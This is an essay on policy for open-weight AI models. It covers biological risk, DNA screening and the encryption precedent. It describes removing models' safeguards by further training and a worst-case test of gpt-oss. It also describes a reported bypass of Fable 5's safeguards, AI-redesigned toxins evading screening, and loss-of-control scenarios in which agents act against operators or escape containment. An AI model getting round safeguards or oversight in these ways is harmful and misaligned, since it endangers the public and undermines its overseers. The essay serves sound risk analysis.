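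Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests and supply filters to run alongside it, but users can leave out the filters or train the model further until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. Enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at best make this slow and expensive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it for other work.

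OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI can't recall any of those copies.

A more durable approach might be to keep dangerous information out of the training data, so that attackers can extract less from the model. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked in some experiments and failed in others. The protection seems to last longer when developers remove material on a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic. But a model trained on little virology is also less useful to people developing vaccines.

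### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly checked whether the released version refused harmful requests. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

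The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without much loss of ability. They then trained it on biology problems and taught it to search the web better. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on one and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

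OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers put even the altered gpt-oss below that level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk.

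This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it measured what a capable attacker could make the model do. It probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models in the same way. The larger weakness is that the verdict depended on written tests and on OpenAI's own rating of o3. Nobody tested the altered model in a laboratory. An attacker can also combine a released model with better tools that appear later, which no test before release can fully anticipate.

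OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material it used to train gpt-oss, but in the experiment the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction.

### The open-weight models of 2026

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on four written tests from SecureBio. The expert scores in this table are rough reference points, because experts often answered only questions in their own fields.

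| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work on human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the test about human pathogens. The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of practical help, but the scores do show that expert-level answers are now freely available.

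Most of these models responded to dangerous questions without any tampering. On a set of 398 high-risk requests, Beam refused 65 per cent, two others refused 61 and 77 per cent, and the remaining ten refused at most 36 per cent. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful, and a model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of how it will behave after retraining.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" because comparable open-weight models already existed. This is a reasonable estimate of the added risk from one more release, but it leaves out the combined effect of all the releases (the "boiling frog" problem).

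*BioTIER* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Giving defenders access first for that long would help mainly with defences that are already nearly ready, since even the fastest vaccine took 326 days.

### Materials and DNA screening

Supporters of open release can reply that information was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to finish, even though all of them had a stocked laboratory and half had AI advice.

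The barrier may be weaker than these examples suggest. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that existing models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. But their evidence is the quality of the models' guidance, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when people try to carry out advice.

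If information is widely available, controls on materials become more important. The main one is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, but a buyer they turn away can try a company that does not screen. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Gounder still described gaps in DNA screening in September 2026.

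AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers on an update, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is the closest biological defence has come to patching software, and it was possible because software does the screening.

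Newer models present a similar challenge. Reflection AI tested whether the 13 models could design DNA orders that would pass screening, and the best earned 46 per cent of the available marks. Nobody ordered any DNA, the test had only ten cases, and other AI models marked the answers, so the result doesn't show that commercial screening would fail at that rate. It is still a reason to keep testing and updating screening software.

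Screening also works better against some attackers than others. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Similarly, export controls on encryption held back the major powers least.

### Would wide access speed up medicine?

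The other half of the reply is that AI helps people develop vaccines and treatments, and open-weight models let more of them use it. Researchers can run such a model on private data, adapt it to a local disease and keep using it if a foreign company withdraws its service. They may also need answers that a cautious closed model refuses to give. Of the 398 requests in the refusal test, 149 concerned legitimate research that others could misuse, so a model that refused them all would also block some defensive research.

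The history of the Covid-19 vaccines suggests a limit to this benefit. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two of the roughly 340 days between the publication of the virus's sequence and the vaccine's US authorization, so even instant design would have saved less than 1 per cent of that time. Most of it went on trials, manufacturing and regulatory review, and distribution took longer still. AI might shorten those stages by predicting which vaccines will fail or by improving production, and it might help scientists prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. But people would still have to test and deliver the vaccines.

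Many medical researchers can also use closed models, so the benefit of open release is limited to what closed models can't provide. The benefit could be large in countries or laboratories without reliable access to them. No trial has measured it, and studies of uplift have focused on possible attackers.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

The existing trials don't show whether releasing a leading open-weight model adds serious marginal risk. The most useful new study would repeat the laboratory trial using current open-weight models with their safeguards removed. It would need one comparison group with only the internet and another with older open-weight models, because people could keep using those models whatever a developer decided about the next release.

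| Question | Finding that suggests serious added risk | Finding that suggests little added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do novices succeed more often in the laboratory? | Several times as many finish with the new model | A large trial rules out even a doubling |
| Do people with some training gain? | The model replaces an experienced colleague | They do no better than with older tools |
| Does screening still work? | Orders designed with the model regularly get through | Nearly all suppliers screen and catch almost all such orders |
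| Can defenders respond in time? | Vaccines still take most of a year to reach people | Detection and treatment reliably contain outbreaks within weeks |

A convincing trial would have to be large. If 6.6 per cent of people finish without the new model, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. In total, that is roughly four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and the results would be much more useful before a release than after it.

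Researchers would also have to connect a trial's result to the chance of a real attack. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and specialists about the laboratory trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. Uplift in a laboratory need not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught. The effect of a doubling also depends on the starting risk, and nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is closer to one in a million or one in a thousand. Doubling it would add one expected catastrophe per million years in the first case and one per thousand years in the second.

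## Does the encryption record apply to open-weight AI models?

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States required a licence before foreigners could use two AI models, much as it had once controlled encryption. A month later, technology companies and the head of Anthropic argued in public about open-weight models, and much of what they said resembled the arguments over encryption in the 1990s.

### The June directive

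On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

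The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied this, saying that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Outsiders have little evidence for judging these claims, because the government's letter gave no details and the comparison with other models is Anthropic's own.

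If Anthropic was right, the government restricted something that anyone could already download. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption allowed this kind of restriction because it did not treat the availability of foreign products as decisive.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the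 time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

As in the 1990s, a rule aimed at foreigners left Americans with a worse product. It also took away a defensive tool that American organizations had been using, for two weeks. Unlike the old export controls, this rule worked immediately, because customers reached the models through servers that Anthropic could shut off. Nobody could have cut off access to PGP or Kimi K2.7 once people had copies. Such an order can therefore block access to a closed model at any time, but to an open-weight model only before its release.

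### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published an open letter defending open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

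Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) takes its historical example from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, rather than from encryption. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose "premature restrictions" because they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find more faults than one company.

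Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and agreed with the signatories that such models widen access and strengthen competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. He also wanted compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

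Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly over who gains more from wide access. They expected it to favour defenders, but he thought it at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Others in the debate have used precedents other than encryption. In a November report on Chinese AI, committee chairmen in the House of Representatives compared open-weight models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). On the day the June controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anyone who makes one of these comparisons has already assumed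 much of the conclusion, which is a reason to check the encryption precedent one feature at a time.

### Where American and Chinese policy stands

Open release is still legal in both countries. An executive order from June set up a voluntary scheme in which American developers can give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days early. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August to exempt open models from the testing plan. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that an open model might face review later if its abilities jumped. The plan therefore covers only models that a company can withdraw. Exempting open models makes sense while American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, but a review after release would be too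 late because the company couldn't withdraw the model.

The government has been more willing to discourage Chinese models than to ban them. By mid-October it had not put any of their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November officials discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, to disclose this on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reposted Reuters story. The House committees found that such models were already widespread in the American economy and often hard to track. Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative, and a bill that advanced in September would promote one (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

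China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's control list, 23 of them in AI, and prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It would regulate the transfer of models to foreign servers but not foreigners' online use of them, and would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). By contrast, the American directive in June cut off online use.

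Chinese policy could still change. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a tension that Beijing has not resolved, and notes that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

### The case for diffusion

A country's restrictions bind only the developers it can reach. If Chinese companies keep releasing models a few months behind the best American closed ones, an American ban would eliminate the American open-weight industry, but the capability would still be available from China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights already. American software companies made the same complaint about foreign ciphers in the 1990s. The argument is stronger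 now because Chinese open-weight models are much closer to the best American products than many of the foreign encryption programs were.

Restriction also delays defenders, who outnumber attackers but are less organized and more likely to obey the rules. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and a security tester needs a model that will not refuse to discuss an attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives sensitive data and authorized security testing as reasons to keep open models available. It also doubts that limits on access would stop sophisticated actors. The June shutdown supports the argument about defenders, since anyone whose defences depended on Mythos 5 lost access without notice, while people using open-weight models kept theirs.

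The argument from outside scrutiny applies less clearly to AI models. Cryptographers trust AES because rivals attacked it in public for years, and anyone with a model's weights can likewise test it in ways its developer did not think of. But a cryptographer can read all of AES, while nobody can read a large model's hundreds of billions of numbers as a program. The House committees warned that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, even though anyone can download them. Outsiders can also find some faults without the weights, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

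Faults are also harder to remove from open-weight models once someone finds them. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who like the fault can keep the old one. Openness is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for removing them, and it helps most when the people running the model want them fixed.

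### Who gains power from closed models

Supporters of diffusion also fear the people who would control access. In July two people told CNBC that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official said the White House did not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Some European politicians called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". According to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), the British government began studying the consequences of losing the leading American models.

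Critics of key escrow worried that whoever held the keys could read private messages. Control over AI could matter more, because people use models for work, research and security as well as communication. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei thought advanced AI was too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

Amodei answered that open weights solve only part of the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run models. Encryption differs in this respect, because a private citizen with a 128-bit cipher is as safe as a government from an attacker who tries every key, however many computers the attacker owns. Open weights prevent others from cutting off a user's access to a model, but when two people download the same one, the person with 100,000 times as many chips can run about 100,000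 times as many copies.

Relying on open weights also leaves users dependent on whoever releases the next model. A good cipher lasts for decades, so anyone who had AES in 2001 did not need its designers to release another, whereas an AI model starts to fall behind within months. The House committees concluded that China uses open release deliberately to make other countries dependent, and that its companies have begun to charge for later models. Open weights therefore protect users better against a sudden shutdown than against a developer that stops sharing new models. Having several independent developers in different countries would give more protection than openness alone.

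Amodei's greatest fear about power is that an authoritarian government will build the most capable models and use them for military dominance or repression. He points out that it could train them in secret. Neither banning open weights nor guaranteeing them would prevent that.

### The case for restriction

An AI model can supply skill, whereas encryption protects information. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed because the group lacked the skill to carry them out, and encryption could not have provided it.

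Major states can probably build or steal a leading AI model, just as serious adversaries in the 1990s already had good ciphers. But restriction is mainly useful against people who can't do either, and stopping most of them is not enough if even one can kill on a large scale.

Release is also a one-way decision. A developer that waits can publish later, while one that publishes can't change its mind. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model would enable a catastrophe costing *L*, *d* is the chance that further testing would reveal the danger, and *s* is the chance that somebody else will release something equally dangerous anyway. If waiting costs *C* in lost benefits, it is worthwhile when

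*p* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose *p* is one in a thousand, *d* is one half, and a three-month wait costs $3 billion. If nobody else would release such a model, waiting is worthwhile for any catastrophe that would cost more than $6 trillion. The International Monetary Fund expected Covid-19 to cost the world economy more than $12 trillion, so a disaster of that size would justify the delay. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else will release an equivalent model, the threshold rises to $30 trillion and the same disaster would not justify the delay. These inputs are invented, but they show how both sides can reason sensibly and still disagree, because one thinks mostly about *L* and the other mostly about *s*.

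The formula also understates the value of waiting by assigning it no benefit if a substitute appears. A few months may be enough for software companies to repair flaws or for DNA suppliers to update their screening, even if someone else then releases a similar model. In 1996, the National Research Council made this argument for keeping some encryption controls. For AI, the argument is stronger when defenders have a definite task to finish than when they would need to develop a new vaccine.

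The case for restriction is weaker on the evidence. Trials have not established that current models let novices make biological weapons, and the risk after a release depends on what a determined user can do with the safeguards removed. Amodei accepts this uncertainty by demanding tests before release. But a test needs a pass mark, and if a government sets it so low that every model passes or so high that none does, the result is the same as deciding without a test.

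### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Strong encryption | Open-weight AI | Whose argument it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | A method that a good programmer can write from a textbook | A trained model that few organizations can make | Restriction, before release |
| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, beyond storage | Diffusion, after release |
| Dependence on chips | Runs on ordinary devices | Needs many advanced chips to train, and often several to run | Restriction |
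| Breadth of use | Secrecy and proof of identity | Almost any work done on a computer | Neither |
| Ease of defence | Protects users once installed | Days to months for software, longer for disease | Restriction, for biology |
| Worst-case harm | Indirect, by hiding an attack | Direct help with mass killing, if models become good enough | Restriction |
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible | Restriction before release, diffusion after it |
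| Speed of improvement | Slow, and little needed after 128 bits | Large changes within months | Neither |

The encryption record is most useful for predicting what happens after a release. Copies will survive any attempt to withdraw them, and old versions will stay in use long after better ones exist. Controls will probably burden honest domestic users along with their targets. Most people will use whatever model comes with their phone or office software, as most people used whatever cipher came with their browser. Filters on those built-in models could therefore stop much casual misuse, even though anyone can download an unfiltered model. They would do less to stop the few people determined to cause a catastrophe.

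Encryption is a poor comparison for AI before a model is released. Academics invented public-key encryption with very little equipment, so the government had no physical material to guard. Training a leading model takes a large stock of advanced chips, which few companies make. This gives governments something closer to the control they have over uranium, which is why Amodei prioritizes controlling chips over controlling weights. Chip controls can widen a lead but can't guarantee one, because smugglers get chips past the controls, better methods reduce the number a developer needs, and distillation lets a developer copy much of another model's ability. The House committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

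Chips matter less for using a model than for training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so running it would take at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Webster estimates that the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. But people can rent a share of such a machine, and at rental prices British testers ran a long simulated attack for little more than a dollar. Companies that rent out chips could watch for misuse, though a customer running a private copy of a model is harder to monitor than one using the developer's own service.

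Stronger encryption also stopped giving criminals anything new once people had ciphers that nobody could break by trying every key. Governments therefore in effect decided only once whether to let encryption spread, but they face that decision again with each generation of AI models. If releasing this year's models proves harmless, that is some evidence that releasing next year's will be too, but it is much weaker than the evidence that a year of safe experience with the AES cipher gives about the following year.

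Two features of AI favor neither side. AI has a wide range of uses, which increases both its benefits and its misuses, and nobody has a way to add them up. AI also improves quickly, so a short delay matters more, but the delay sets back attackers and defenders who rely on open weights by the same amount.

### Are model weights protected speech?

The *Bernstein* opinion, which treated encryption source code as speech, has no binding force because the court withdrew it. In a more durable ruling in Peter Junger's case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. The next year another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

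Weights fit the reasoning in *Bernstein* less well than source code does. Programmers write and read source code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read an argument in them. They are closer to the machine instructions that Judge Fletcher's opinion did not rule on. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can check results and study how a model works, and for many experiments a written description would not be enough. A court could reasonably give publishing weights some protection, but probably not enough to defeat a narrow rule against a well-documented danger.

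Courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance, and a requirement that AI models pass a safety test before release would be such a rule. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because he thought the harm might be irreparable. The government dropped the case that September after other people published similar information. A government trying to stop the release of a dangerous model could cite the judge's reasoning, while a developer arguing that the same capability is already available could point to why the case was dropped.

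Much would depend on how the government wrote the rule. Fletcher objected to the encryption licence because it lacked clear criteria, firm deadlines and review by a judge. Anthropic similarly complained that it had received no written details of the danger behind the June directive, and it asked for a transparent legal process based on technical facts. But the directive raised a weaker free-speech issue than *Bernstein* did, because it cut customers off from a service and did not forbid anyone to publish research.

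A ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise the question of whether Americans have a free speech right to receive them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. It is unclear whether the same right covers a file that people mainly want to run. Even if American courts ruled for free speech on every point, Chinese companies could still stop publishing their weights.

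### Losing control of AI

AI also carries a risk that encryption did not, known in the field as loss of control, because a cipher has no aims and takes no actions of its own. An AI model working as an agent can pursue a task in ways its operators did not intend, and a sufficiently capable one might do serious harm that they could not stop. At worst, the result would be a catastrophe that nobody wanted, which deterring or arresting malicious users would not prevent.

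In one view, diffusion makes this worse. A company running a closed model can monitor it, correct it or shut it down. After an open release, careless users can remove the safety training and give the model access to money, tools and other computers, and no one can switch off all the copies. More operators also mean more chances for a mistake. If each of *n* operators independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is

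1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each operator independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent for ten operators, 10 per cent for a hundred and 63 per cent for a thousand. Independence is doubtful, because copies of one model share its faults. Most operators would also have far less computing power than a leading laboratory. But the calculation shows why even a small risk per operator matters when there are many operators.

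Competition adds to the concern. The signatories of the July letter want more of it because it speeds up innovation, but it can also lead a developer to test a model for two weeks instead of two months.

The opposite view is that secrecy is the greater danger. The most capable systems appear first inside a few companies, which have commercial reasons to trust their own products. Outside researchers with access to weights can look for hidden faults, test methods of control and publish what they find. A variety of models would also limit the damage from a fault in any one of them, and some might detect or block harmful actions by others. This would fail if similar training had given them all the same faults.

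The break-in at Hugging Face in July supports part of each argument. The models belonged to OpenAI and escaped from a controlled research environment, so keeping weights closed did not prevent the failure. But Kahn reports that OpenAI was then able to pause parts of its training for two weeks, keep some of its largest runs on hold and tighten its monitoring. If thousands of people outside OpenAI had been running the same models, no one could have made them all take such steps.

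Diffusion therefore seems more likely to worsen loss of control once models can do great harm without supervision, because nobody could then stop every copy. For weaker models, the benefit to research may well outweigh the added risk, since people can survive mistakes and learn from them. Developers could get some of that benefit without a public release by letting independent researchers examine the weights on secure computers. This would work only if developers could not choose researchers who were likely to approve or stop them from publishing unfavorable findings.
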